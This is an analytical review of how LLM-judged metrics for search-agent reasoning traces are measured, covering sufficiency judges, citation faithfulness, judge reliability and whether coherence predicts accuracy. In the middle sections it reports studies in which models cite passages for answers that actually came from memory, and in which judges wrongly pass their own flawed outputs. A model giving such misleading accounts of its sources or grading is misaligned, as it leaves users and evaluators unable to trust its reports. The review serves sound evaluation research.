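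Joren and colleagues are not entirely consistent about such cases either. They require the text to resolve an ambiguous question, yet they accept text about two people named Mia, who play different sports, as sufficient for "What sport does Mia play?" They reason that the text answers the question for either Mia. By that reasoning, the Splash passages might also be sufficient, but a good answer would then have to mention both shows.

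### How accurate sufficiency judges are

Joren and colleagues tested their judges on 115 pairs of questions and texts that people had labelled. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the labels 93.0% of the time with one worked example in its instructions, and 87.0% without it. Checking only whether the text contained the reference answer matched the labels 80.9% of the time. With only 115 pairs, the true rate behind the 93.0% could plausibly be anywhere from 87 to 96%.

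The judge may also have been too strict on other data. It found the text insufficient for 55.4% of the sampled MuSiQue questions, although these came from the part of the dataset meant to be answerable from the passages supplied.

Chen, Hua and Xiao's newer test is harder for judges because it uses matched pairs, each containing a sufficient case and a similar insufficient one. The researchers or the creators of the original datasets made the insufficient case by replacing a passage, deleting one or changing the question. Given Joren and colleagues' instructions, GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, scored 0.784 at ranking the sufficient case higher, where a tie counts as half and chance is 0.5.

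The ties, where GPT-6 Luna gave both cases in a pair the same verdict, are more informative than the score. They made up 26 to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. One of the two verdicts in each tie must be wrong, so its error rate, counted by pairs, was at least 13% on every dataset and over 28% on the worst. When its verdicts differed, it was usually right.

Chen, Hua and Xiao built a small scorer called RINSE that reached 0.837. It combines three signals, one for each way that evidence can fall short:

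- whether the passages cover every part of the question
- whether any passage contains text that looks like an answer
- whether a small language model that reads the passages together treats them as sufficient

RINSE's graded scores avoid most ties, which probably explains part of its lead. It scored only 0.684 on SQuAD 2.0, where the questions a passage can't answer are still close to its subject.

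*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) presents Certify, which calculates whether the evidence is sufficient instead of relying on a judge's impression. It starts from the facts stated in the passages and adds every conclusion that follows from them under its rules. The evidence is sufficient if the resulting set contains the answer. Unlike Yan and colleagues' backward search, Certify doesn't need a reference answer. When something is missing, it identifies the open requirement to search for next. Its guarantee depends on correctly identifying the requirements and the links between facts, which is difficult with ordinary prose.

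These error rates matter for the published Thinker scores because Thinker leads ReSearch on answerability by only 3.6 percentage points. If GPT-4 graded one format slightly more leniently than the other, that alone could account for the gap.

### What models do with sufficient and insufficient text

Sufficient passages don't guarantee a correct answer. Joren and colleagues found that the models they tested still gave wrong answers, usually more often than they declined to answer. Sometimes the reference answer disagreed with the source. In other cases the model had all the facts but failed to combine them or do the arithmetic.

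Models also correctly answered 35 to 62% of questions with insufficient text. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these answers to knowledge from training. They also found that some were probably lucky guesses between two options, and that a passage can supply one fact the model lacks while the model recalls the rest. For example, a passage might name McDonald, and the model might recall the year McDonald died.

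Having passages can make a model less likely to decline a question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Chen, Hua and Xiao told 12 smaller models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. A confident sub-answer is therefore poor evidence that the passages were sufficient.

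### Repaired searches

Thinker had to reword its query to find the director of *Hit Parade of 1947*, so that lookup took two searches. If each of the other three lookups succeeds at the first attempt, the score depends on what the judge counts:

- By search, four of five succeed, or 80%.
- By sub-problem, all four lookups end with sufficient passages, or 100%.
- If the trace passes only when every search succeeds, it fails.

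The rubric's wording favours counting by sub-problem, but Xu and colleagues' illustration of the four faults suggests otherwise. In it, ReSearch searches for when John H. Auer died, then repeats the search for "John H. Auer, film director". This appears to be their example of inefficient search, although Thinker similarly rewords its query about the film.

ReSearch has a more serious problem here because it named Auer as the director, whereas Thinker found McDonald. Passages could fully answer its question about Auer's death and still be useless for the film question, but a judge who checks one sub-problem at a time would pass them.

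Allowing a second search per sub-problem clearly helps on multi-hop questions. When Xu and colleagues did this, Thinker's exact match on HotpotQA rose from 0.375 to 0.420. On TriviaQA, whose questions usually need only one fact, it rose from 0.627 to 0.632. It would make sense to grade the passages by sub-problem, so that a model keeps credit for recovering from a bad result, and to report separately how many searches it used.

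### Skipped searches

Sub-problems that Thinker answers from memory have no passages to grade, and neither does the final comparison in the film plan.

How the judge treats skipped searches can affect the score more than the differences between models do. Suppose a model skips the search in 16 of 100 lookups, and the passages for 80 of the other 84 are sufficient. The score is 96% if the judge passes the skipped lookups, 80% if it fails them, and 95% if it leaves them out. GPT-4 gave Thinker 0.958, so it probably didn't fail many traces for skipped searches, unless Thinker rarely skipped searches on HotpotQA.

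Leaving out skipped searches could also bias the comparison by making Thinker look worse than a model that searches for everything. On TriviaQA, Thinker skipped 21.6% of searches for questions it answered correctly but only 6.5% for those it got wrong. The skipped searches were probably the easier ones, and would often have found good passages.

A fairer method would be to mark these steps as "no evidence retrieved" and report their share. The grader could then run the missing searches and check whether the passages support the remembered answers. This would test the decision to skip the search without counting the new passages as evidence in the original trace.

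### Separating the model from the search engine

If no passage gives McDonald's date of death, the model may have written a vague query, the search engine may have ranked the right document too low, or the collection may not contain that document. An answerability score does not distinguish between these causes.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that can separate them. It has 830 difficult questions and a collection of 100,195 documents in which people have marked the evidence for each question. Because the collection is fixed, researchers can change either the model or the search engine.

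Replacing BM25, a traditional search engine that matches words, with one that compares meanings raised the share of the marked evidence that GPT-5 retrieved from 61.7% to 79.0% and its accuracy from 55.9% to 70.1%. GPT-5 also made slightly fewer searches. Changing the model while keeping BM25 had an even larger effect. GPT-4.1 retrieved 16.4% of the evidence and GPT-5 retrieved 61.7%, partly because GPT-5 searched more than twice as often.

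Later work extends this design. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) keeps the collection but lets a model explore the files with command-line tools instead of a search index. *CORE* (2026) describes a version that moves questions from *BrowseComp-Plus* to a much larger collection of about 553 million documents that other researchers assembled independently. That version keeps a question only if people and automated checks confirm that the new collection supports every step.

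Even with a fixed engine and collection, the models may ask different questions. One may search for McDonald's death while another searches for Auer's. To compare how well models write queries, a researcher could:

1. give every model the same sub-problem, with the correct answers to any earlier ones filled in
2. run all the queries through the same engine and collection, returning the same number of passages
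3. have a judge grade the passages without knowing which model wrote the query

The researcher would compare search engines by replaying the recorded queries through a second engine, and would examine the collection by adding or removing documents and replaying the queries again.

The Thinker study didn't use the same retrieval setup for all three models when it graded them with its rubric. Xu and colleagues did run a more closely matched comparison of exact match, in which all three models used the same engine, three passages per search and the same 26,990 documents. On HotpotQA, Thinker and ReSearch both scored 0.538 and Search-R1 scored 0.545. Thinker had scored only 0.421 on HotpotQA in the main experiment, so the retrieval setup, along with a different sample of questions, can change a result by more than ten points. Having GPT-4 grade the traces from the matched comparison would be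 useful.

### Whether the model used the passages

A passage can support an answer without having influenced it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on it. A model that already knows the capital of Germany might write "Berlin" and then look for a document to cite, which they call post-rationalisation.

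To look for it, they tested Command R+, a model trained to answer questions from documents and cite them. After the model answered a question, the researchers took a short cited phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document. They then asked the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered document for that phrase.

Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when that document was a random one. The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. The model apparently often cites a document because it contains the right words.

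In their abstract, Wallat and colleagues describe this result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which overstates it. The 57% is the rate at which the model cited documents that they had altered to attract citations. It doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are post-rationalised. The model could also have taken its answer from the original document and added the altered one as a second source. They acknowledge assuming that the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer.

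Changing the fact itself is a more direct test. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, find a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it throughout the passages, and ask the question again. In the film trace, they might change 1980 to 1999. The model relied on the passages if it now writes 1999, and on memory if it still writes 1980.

Across six small models, 1.2 to 15.7% of the answers that could be classified came from memory. The four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100% of these answers from memory, about as often as they did to answers from the passages.

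The exact rate depends on the replacement. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the new date was 2 to 5 years from the original and 16.3% when the new date was 120 to 200 years away. The model may have rejected the implausible dates, so an answer counted as memory in this test could have come from the passages if the date had been left unchanged. In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model gave both dates and objected that the source seemed wrong.

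In an early version of the test, the researchers changed the text of each passage but not its title. A model could still read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and the test would wrongly count its answer as coming from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

Abbas and colleagues also report that an automatic check of whether passages support an answer did no better than chance at detecting answers from memory. They argue that such checks are bound to fail because a model cites passages that agree with its memorized answer. That explanation holds for ordinary passages but not for their experiment, in which no passage contained the memorized value after the edit. A good support check should have caught most of these answers, so the result mainly shows that their checker was weak.

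Removing a passage is simpler than editing it, but the result is harder to interpret. If the answer stays the same, the model may have found the fact in another passage or remembered it. In Abbas and colleagues' comparison, measures based on removing one passage at a time were only slightly to moderately better than chance at telling whether a model had used a passage or its memory. *ProvenAI* (2026) still includes removal as one of three separate scores, alongside whether the answer is correct and whether the cited sources match the expected ones. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) instead examines the model's internal computation, because a model can write identical text whether it read a fact or remembered it.

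Removing a passage can also reveal that it helped the model write its next query. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter search agent on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed each passage the agent had read and replayed the rest of the search. One question was which political party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. A passage identified the governor as Linda Lingle but didn't mention her party. Without that passage, the agent never learned whose party to look up.

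Across 23,322 observations, a passage's usefulness on its own was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removing it (ρ = −0.026). About 36% of the passages helped the search but didn't improve an answer to the original question when read alone. Some of these effects may be accidental, since removing any text can change what a model writes next.

The example also supports the Thinker rubric's choice to compare passages with sub-problems instead of the original question. A passage that names McDonald can't show which director died first, but it fully answers "Who directed *Hit Parade of 1947*?" The comparison works best when the trace states its sub-problems, as Thinker's does. With a free-form trace, the judge may have to infer the sub-problem from the search query alone, and a badly worded query can hide what the model was trying to find.

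## How reliable the judge is

GPT-4 assigned the published Thinker scores, and Xu and colleagues report no human check of them. Tests of other rubric judges give some idea of how much to trust such scores, and they suggest a way to test the four criteria directly.

### One grading call

Xu and colleagues don't publish their prompt, but *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) includes its prompt in full. The paper studies how typos and other harmless changes to a question affect language models. In it, GPT-5 graded the reasoning Claude Opus 4.5 wrote on multiple-choice questions.

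GPT-5 received the question, the answer options, the correct answer, and the reasoning trace without its final answer. It gave the trace 0 to 100 points each for logical coherence, completeness of steps, clarity, and justification of the answer, plus an overall score. The prompt describes a low, medium, and high range for each. For coherence, 0 to 30 means "Incoherent, contradictory, or illogical reasoning". GPT-5 returned all five scores in one reply, with a short explanation.

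The prompt tells GPT-5 to ignore whether the model was right, but GPT-5 has access to the correct answer and can often infer the model's answer from its last few steps. It might therefore grade traces that lead to a wrong answer more strictly. None of the four Thinker questions requires the final answer, so a judge applying them would do better without it.

Finer scales allow partial credit but are harder to use consistently. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model sort students' short science answers into two, three or five categories. Its accuracy fell from 76% with two categories to 57% with five. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because five categories leave more ways to be wrong.

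A judge can also grade all the criteria in one call or each criterion in a separate call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) calls these whole-rubric and per-criterion judgments. Both give a verdict on every criterion, but a film trace would need one call under the first method and four under the second.

Finally, someone has to combine the verdicts. Romanou and colleagues kept only the overall score. The Thinker study's "Overall" appears to require a pass on all four criteria. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, a benchmark of 820 reasoning problems, ask the judge how confident it is in each verdict and use this formula:

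score = (1/n) Σ s_i c_i

Here n is the number of criteria, s_i is the score on criterion i, and c_i is the judge's confidence in that score, with s_i and c_i both ranging from 0 to 1. If a trace passes all four criteria and the judge is fully confident about three but 60% confident about the fourth, the trace scores 0.9. A trace with sound reasoning can therefore lose points because the judge is unsure.

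### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious way to check a judge is to count how often it agrees with a person. This is misleading when almost every trace passes, because two judges who both pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whether or not they read the traces. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed agreement. p_e is the agreement expected if each judge kept the same pass rate but reached verdicts independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

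Suppose two judges each pass 97% of traces. By chance, both would pass 0.97² = 94.09% of traces and both would fail 0.03² = 0.09%, so p_e is about 94.2%. If they actually agree on 95% of traces, then:

κ = (0.95 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418) ≈ 0.14

Out of 1,000 traces, each judge fails 30, but only 5 of these are the same traces. The judges agree about which traces are acceptable but hardly at all about which are faulty, which is what a developer most needs to know.

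GPT-4 gave scores for order ranging from 0.955 to 0.989. If these are pass rates, a judge who passed every Thinker trace on order without reading any would agree with GPT-4 98.9% of the time and have a kappa of 0. A random sample of 100 Thinker traces would contain about one failure on order, so a useful human check would have to deliberately include more faulty traces.

Kappa values are hard to compare across tests with different pass rates. Two judges who each pass 97% of traces must agree on 98.6% of them to reach a kappa of 0.76. With a more even mix of passes and failures, 89% agreement can be enough.

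### Measured reliability

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics with specific checks for each maths problem, such as whether the solution expands a product correctly. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, decides whether a solution satisfies each item and which step the item concerns. Two of the paper's authors labelled the same 664 items from 100 traces. The judge agreed with them on 89.3% of items, with a kappa of 0.76. When the judge and the authors both named a specific step, they named the same one 80.7% of the time.

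The judge's verdicts on the rubric items were also consistent, agreeing 98.3% of the time when it graded each of ten traces ten times. But the human labels came from two people who had designed the method, and Xie and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 cases that each pair one criterion with either a research report or the full record of a programming agent's work. Two groups of people labelled every case separately and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.808) before resolving their differences.

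The judges' scores are balanced accuracies, which average how often a judge accepts criteria that the output meets and how often it rejects criteria that the output doesn't meet. A judge that passes everything scores 50%. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7%, and the best judge of programming records, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. Human annotators averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the programming records against the final labels, so the best models were about as accurate.

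The programming records are closer in form to search traces, because they include tool calls, failed attempts and repairs. But they average 49,400 tokens, much longer than most search traces, so they may be harder to judge. On research reports, nearly all the judges did worse on criteria about logic than on criteria about format. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 86.4% on logic and 95.1% on format.

Judges that use a rubric like Thinker's are probably less reliable than these results suggest, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on subjective preference or combined several independent conditions. Thinker's hierarchy question, whether a breakdown is "logically structured and easy to follow", arguably does both.

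*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested judges by planting faults in 450 maths solutions in which people had marked every step as correct. In each solution, a language model rewrote one middle step so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it. When judges saw only that step and the ones before it, they caught 83 to 95% of the faults. They also rejected 10 to 30% of the original, correct steps.

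Judges found it harder to find the fault in a whole trace:

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an error in the damaged trace | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Named the right step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Reported an error in the intact trace | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

False alarms at this rate would far outnumber real faults in a set of mostly good traces. If 30 of 1,000 traces were faulty, o4-mini would correctly flag about 28 of them and wrongly flag about 392 others. GPT-4 evidently had a much lower false-alarm rate in the Thinker study, since it marked down fewer than 5% of traces on order. Missed faults are the greater concern with a judge that marks down so few traces.

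Mittal and Arike also deleted steps and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps missing, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1 gave the same traces 2.2 on average when it could see the original solution and the deleted steps. Since those reference ratings also came from a model, the size of the error is uncertain. But the result gives more reason to doubt that a judge would notice that the four-line film plan lacks the second director's date of death.

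### The halo effect

Separate scores are useful only if they measure separate things. The halo effect, which psychologists described in human raters a century ago, occurs when a rater's overall impression influences every rating. A judge who likes Thinker's numbered plan might also give it a high score for granularity without considering the size of the sub-problems.

In *Brittlebench*, every pair of GPT-5's five scores had a correlation of at least 0.9, so Romanou and colleagues used only the overall score. All five scores came from the same reply, so one impression could easily have shaped them all.

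The other explanation is that the qualities really do occur together. A model that misreads a garbled question may skip steps, contradict itself and write unclearly in the same trace. The definitions also overlap. In the prompt, coherence covers whether each step follows from the previous one, and completeness covers whether any critical step is missing, so one gap can fairly lower both scores. In their clinical rubric, Jiang and colleagues let a single error lower several scores if it meets each definition, and they ask raters to record the error once and list the scores it affects.

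*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tried to separate the two explanations using student essays. The analysis predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion, then correlates the prediction errors across criteria. If a judge is unexpectedly generous about both grammar and argument in the same essays, the errors correlate, which suggests a halo. Across 12 language models grading Portuguese essays, this correlation averaged 0.26. The raw scores correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, mostly because good writers tend to do well on everything.

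Trained human raters showed at least as much halo as the models. On the first of two sets of English essays, the models' median was 0.19, and the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second set, the models' median was 0.37, and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because the estimates change considerably with the method of calculation.

If "Overall" is the share of traces that pass all four criteria, GPT-4's verdicts on a Thinker trace probably didn't all follow from one impression of it (a halo effect). A strong halo effect would concentrate the failures in the same traces, but the overall scores are close to what independent failures would produce. The verdicts could still be wrong.

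### Damaging one property at a time

Correlations between scores can't settle whether a judge tells the four criteria apart, because real traces may be good or bad in several ways at once. An experiment can break that link. A researcher would take traces that pass on every criterion, damage one property, leave the rest intact, and see whether only the matching score falls. For the film trace, the edits could be:

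| Damage | Score that should fall |
|---|---|
| Add a sub-problem about the running time of *Hit Parade of 1947*, with a passage that answers it | Hierarchy |
| Move the search for McDonald's death ahead of the one that finds his name | Order |
| Merge sub-problems 3 and 4, but keep the passages for both | Granularity |
| Replace the passage on McDonald's death with one that omits the date | Answerability |

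Removing sub-problem 4 would be a more serious fault in the hierarchy, but it would test the hierarchy score less cleanly. The final comparison would lack an input, so a judge could reasonably lower the score for order as well.

For each damage i and criterion j, the researcher would calculate:

F_ij = share of traces that fail criterion j after damage i

For an ideal judge, F_ij would be 1 where the damage matches the criterion and 0 everywhere else. A low value for a matching pair means the judge misses the fault. A high value for any other pair means either that the judge lets one fault affect its scores on other criteria (a halo effect) or that the edit damaged more than it was meant to.

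People should check the edited traces before the judge grades them, to see whether an edit damaged more than one criterion or whether a failure on one criterion lowered the judge's grade on another (a halo effect). Suppose that after two sub-problems are merged, the judge fails 80% of traces on granularity and 60% on hierarchy, although people see nothing wrong with the hierarchy. The researcher could then repeat the test with a separate call for each criterion. If hierarchy failures dropped to 10%, a halo effect would be the likely cause.

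Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, use edits of this kind to compare rubrics. A language model changes a medical answer as little as possible so that it passes or fails chosen criteria, and the researchers measure how the answer's score on a different rubric changes. Edits that made answers fail one rubric also lowered their scores on the other, while edits that made them pass raised those scores little. Damage on one set of criteria seems to carry over easily to another, so checking the edits is especially important.

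The test also needs harmless edits that should leave every score unchanged. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, define two measures for this:

S = P(verdict stays the same after an irrelevant edit)

R = P(verdict changes after a relevant edit)

A judge that passes everything has a perfect S and an R of 0, so neither measure means much alone. Chen and colleagues tested how well seven judges could tell whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. In a comparison that required an S of at least 0.90, the judges averaged 0.945 on S but only 0.319 on R, which means they were stable but missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered.

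Whether an edit is irrelevant depends on the criterion. Rewriting a numbered plan as a paragraph shouldn't affect the granularity score, but it could justifiably lower the hierarchy score, because the Thinker rubric includes whether the breakdown is easy to follow.

### Length, style and the choice of judge

Earlier judges often preferred longer answers, but the evidence on newer ones is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured this bias at below 0.011 in all 21 of its judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports larger effects. Three of its five judges preferred answers with added text (+0.24 to +0.44), Claude slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Reasoning before the verdict makes judges less sensitive to most irrelevant features. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), it raised average consistency across several biases from 83–91%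 to 91–94%, though length remained the hardest case.

Much of this work has judges choose between two answers, so it applies only loosely to rubric grading. It also doesn't test the stylistic difference that matters most for the Thinker results, which is between a numbered plan and free-form reasoning.

Judges' bias toward their own outputs does carry over to rubrics. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on criteria that a program could check. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own. This bias is less of a concern in the Thinker study, because GPT-4 wasn't grading its own traces.

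The effect of the choice of judge depends on what the rubric specifies. According to *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in exam scores when the rubric included the official answer. In Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays, it accounted for 16.7%. The most lenient and most severe models were 219 points apart on a scale of 1,000, although all 12 agreed with people about equally well on which essays were better. The four Thinker questions have no official answers, so they are probably closer to essay criteria.

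Rankings of models tend to be more stable across judges than scores are. Patel and colleagues had five judges grade the same answers. The judges' leniency differed by up to 8.2 percentage points, but they ranked the models almost identically, with an average correlation of 0.996.

A small difference in strictness could still change the Thinker study's overall scores considerably. Suppose a stricter judge lowered every model's score on each criterion by five points, and failures on different criteria were independent. The share of Thinker's traces passing all four criteria would fall from 0.88 to 0.71, and ReSearch's from 0.68 to 0.54. Thinker would keep most of its lead, assuming the judge is equally strict with both formats, which nobody has tested.

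Updates to a model can change its grading too. Sunkavalli found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered essay scores by 133 points out of 1,000. Anyone repeating the Thinker evaluation with a different version of GPT-4 might therefore get different scores for the same traces.

### Anchors, separate calls and several judges

For granularity, the anchor could be that a trace passes if each sub-problem contains one lookup or one inference, as in the five-step film plan. Patel and colleagues require each criterion to check one thing and include the expected result, such as "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters". An equivalent for the film question would be "Has a step for finding when the director of *Khiladi 420* died".

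*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that more detailed instructions made judges' scores less sensitive to the wording of the prompt but did little to help judges tell better answers from worse ones. On one of its datasets, the reliability of coherence scores was 0.40 to 0.68, below the usual minimum of 0.7. Peng and colleagues tried stricter wording, telling judges to require that each criterion be explicitly and completely satisfied. On programming records, the effect ranged from a gain of 11.8 points for one model to a loss of 9.2 for another.

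The evidence for separate calls is better. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper models score each essay criterion in its own call, the median halo correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. In Peng and colleagues' tests on programming records, every judge became less accurate once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. On the shorter research reports, the changes were small and in both directions. Four separate calls per search trace would cost more, but they seem worthwhile for an evaluation meant for publication. Some shared influence would remain, because the judge would see the same numbered plan each time.

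Asking one judge repeatedly reduces only random errors. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. A judge as consistent as the one in Xie and colleagues' study would gain very little, because it would repeat its mistakes.

Judges based on different models are more likely to correct one another's errors. Among the three leading judges that Peng and colleagues compared, the average overlap in errors was 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on programming records. Mittal and Arike suggest that combining their judges could catch over 98% of broken steps. But if one objection were enough to fail a step, false alarms would also add up, so a majority vote would be safer. Pombal and colleagues found that using several judges reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

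When judges disagree, a person can decide. Deng and colleagues ran their judge ten times on each answer and kept only the verdicts on which enough runs agreed. With two categories, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 81.1% as they raised the agreement threshold, while the share of answers the judge could grade without a person fell from 98.2% to 85.6%.

Human grades can also correct a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. In Sunkavalli's study, adjusting each model's average to match 100 human-graded essays reduced the typical error from 191 to 160 points out of 1,000. The remaining error came largely from disagreements about particular essays, which adjusting the average cannot fix.

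## Whether better scores go with better answers

On HotpotQA, Thinker scored much higher than ReSearch on coherence but was almost no more accurate. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, Thinker's overall coherence score was 0.904, compared with 0.705 for ReSearch and 0.638 for Search-R1. Its exact match score was 0.421, compared with 0.419 for ReSearch and 0.370 for Search-R1. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came between Search-R1 and ReSearch, where coherence rose much less than it did between ReSearch and Thinker.

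Other exact-match results from Xu and colleagues point both ways:

| Test | Search-R1 | ReSearch | Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 3B models | 0.324 | 0.356 | 0.400 |
| HotpotQA, 7B models | 0.370 | 0.419 | 0.421 |
| HotpotQA, 7B models, authors' own corpus | 0.545 | 0.538 | 0.538 |
| HotpotQA, 14B models | 0.436 | – | 0.429 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, 7B models | 0.414 | 0.412 | 0.469 |
| Average of seven test sets, 7B models | 0.385 | 0.411 | 0.452 |

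Thinker is clearly more accurate with the smallest models and on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Search-R1 is slightly ahead in two of the four HotpotQA rows, and its lead on the paper's own corpus is only seven questions in 1,000. The paper gives rubric scores only for HotpotQA, so a reader can't check whether Thinker's traces were also more coherent on the tests where it was more accurate.

Three systems are too few to establish a correlation. The overall coherence scores have a correlation of 0.72 with the main 7B results on HotpotQA, but −0.69 if the results from the paper's own corpus replace the main ones. With three points, a correlation has to exceed 0.997 to pass the usual 5% significance test.

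Accuracy can also rise without a change of format. When Xu and colleagues trained Thinker further with reinforcement learning, its exact-match score on HotpotQA rose from 0.421 to 0.497, although it still planned and searched in the same way.

### Across models, across questions and within one question

A correlation between coherence and accuracy can have different causes, depending on whether it is measured across models or across questions. Across models, a better model may both plan more clearly and know more facts, even if the clear plans don't improve its answers. Across questions for a single model, the correlation can come from difficulty, because easy questions tend to get both a coherent trace and a right answer.

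The most informative comparison is between several traces that one model writes for one question, since this holds both the model and the difficulty fixed. A researcher could measure how often a right trace outscores a wrong one:

A = P(s_right > s_wrong) + ½ P(s_right = s_wrong)

Here s_right and s_wrong are the coherence scores of a right trace and a wrong trace chosen at random for the same question. A value of 0.5 means the score is no better than chance at separating right traces from wrong ones.

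Suppose every trace for an easy question scores 0.9 and 90% of the answers are right, while every trace for a hard question scores 0.6 and 40% are right. The question with the higher coherence score also has the higher accuracy, but A is 0.5 for each question. The score would help a developer predict which question the model is more likely to get wrong, but not choose among its answers to either one.

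### A score based on the structure of arguments

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, report a strong correlation. They trained a small language model to label each sentence of a trace with its role in the argument. Six labels come from a model of argument by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin: claim, data, warrant (the reasoning that connects data to a claim), backing (support for a warrant), qualifier and rebuttal. The other two, monitoring and evaluation, build on the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people keep track of their own thinking. The score is:

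TRACE = 0.7V + 0.3C, where C = ½((N_good − N_bad) / N_total + 1)

V averages how well each sentence's labels match a list of approved combinations. A plain claim gets 1, and a claim with a qualifier gets 0.5. C depends on the transitions between sentences. Data followed by a claim is a good transition, a self-check followed by another is a bad one, and most others are neutral.

Suppose the film trace ends with three sentences: McDonald died in 1980, the other director died in 2017, so the answer is *Hit Parade of 1947*. The labels are data, data and claim. V is 1, one of the two transitions is good, and the score is 0.925. If the model writes 2020 instead of 1980 and picks the wrong film, the labels and the score stay the same.

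Kim and Yang scored 26,320 traces by seven models on 39 tests. Average scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.741 across the 273 pairs of model and test. This figure is not a correlation between individual traces' scores and the correctness of their answers. For individual models, the correlation across the 39 tests was between 0.78 and 0.91. Differences in difficulty between tests could explain much of the correlation. Qwen-Flash, for example, scored 0.636 on school maths, where it was 99% accurate, and 0.442 on a graduate-level history test, where it was 40% accurate.

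Comparing models on the same test removes that problem, but the correlation varies widely between tests. Calculated from the paper's averages, it is 0.92 on the science questions of GPQA and 0.71 on the college subjects of MMLU, but only about 0.3 on the AIME maths competition. On the school-level tests GSM8K and ARC, where most models are close to 100% accurate, it is slightly negative. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1 answered 92% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 32%, yet their average scores were 0.581 and 0.582.

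The 0.741 is probably also inflated, because Kim and Yang tried many combinations of good and bad transitions and kept the one whose scores correlated best with accuracy.

The comparison between traces with right and wrong answers pools different models and questions. Traces with right answers scored higher by 0.038 in business, economics and law and by 0.071 in the natural sciences. Differences between models can be larger than these gaps. On GSM8K, two models that were both 99% accurate scored 0.751 and 0.620.

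Another of their tests holds the question fixed, but it compares two different models and uses GPT-4.1's preference instead of a correct answer. GPT-4.1 preferred the model with the higher TRACE score 64.4% of the time in maths, 55.8% in coding and 50.0% in creative writing. In maths, it preferred the model with the longer reasoning only 36.8% of the time, so picking the shorter reasoning would have matched its choice about 63.2% of the time. The maths percentages are consistent with a set of 87 questions, in which case picking the higher score would match GPT-4.1's choice on one more question than picking the shorter reasoning.

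### Relevance, coherence and correct steps

In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, experts labelled steps for both coherence and relevance. A step is relevant if it addresses a necessary part of the problem. Among solutions with at least one invalid step, 52% of those whose steps were all relevant and coherent reached the right answer, compared with 24% of the rest.

The sample contained only about 50 flawed solutions. If the two groups were equal in size, the figures would be 13 of 25 and 6 of 25. The solutions also came from several models and answered different questions, so easier questions might account for some of the gap.

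Xie and colleagues provide a larger sample on whether steps are correct, which is closer to validity than to coherence. They had a language model judge each step of 1,000 maths solutions by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their table covers 997 of them:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 194 | 18 |
| At least one wrong step | 194 | 591 |

When every step was correct, the answer was right 92% of the time, compared with 25% when at least one step was wrong. But half of the right answers came from solutions with a wrong step, so a right answer is poor evidence that the steps were correct. These solutions also answered different problems, so difficulty again accounts for some of the difference.

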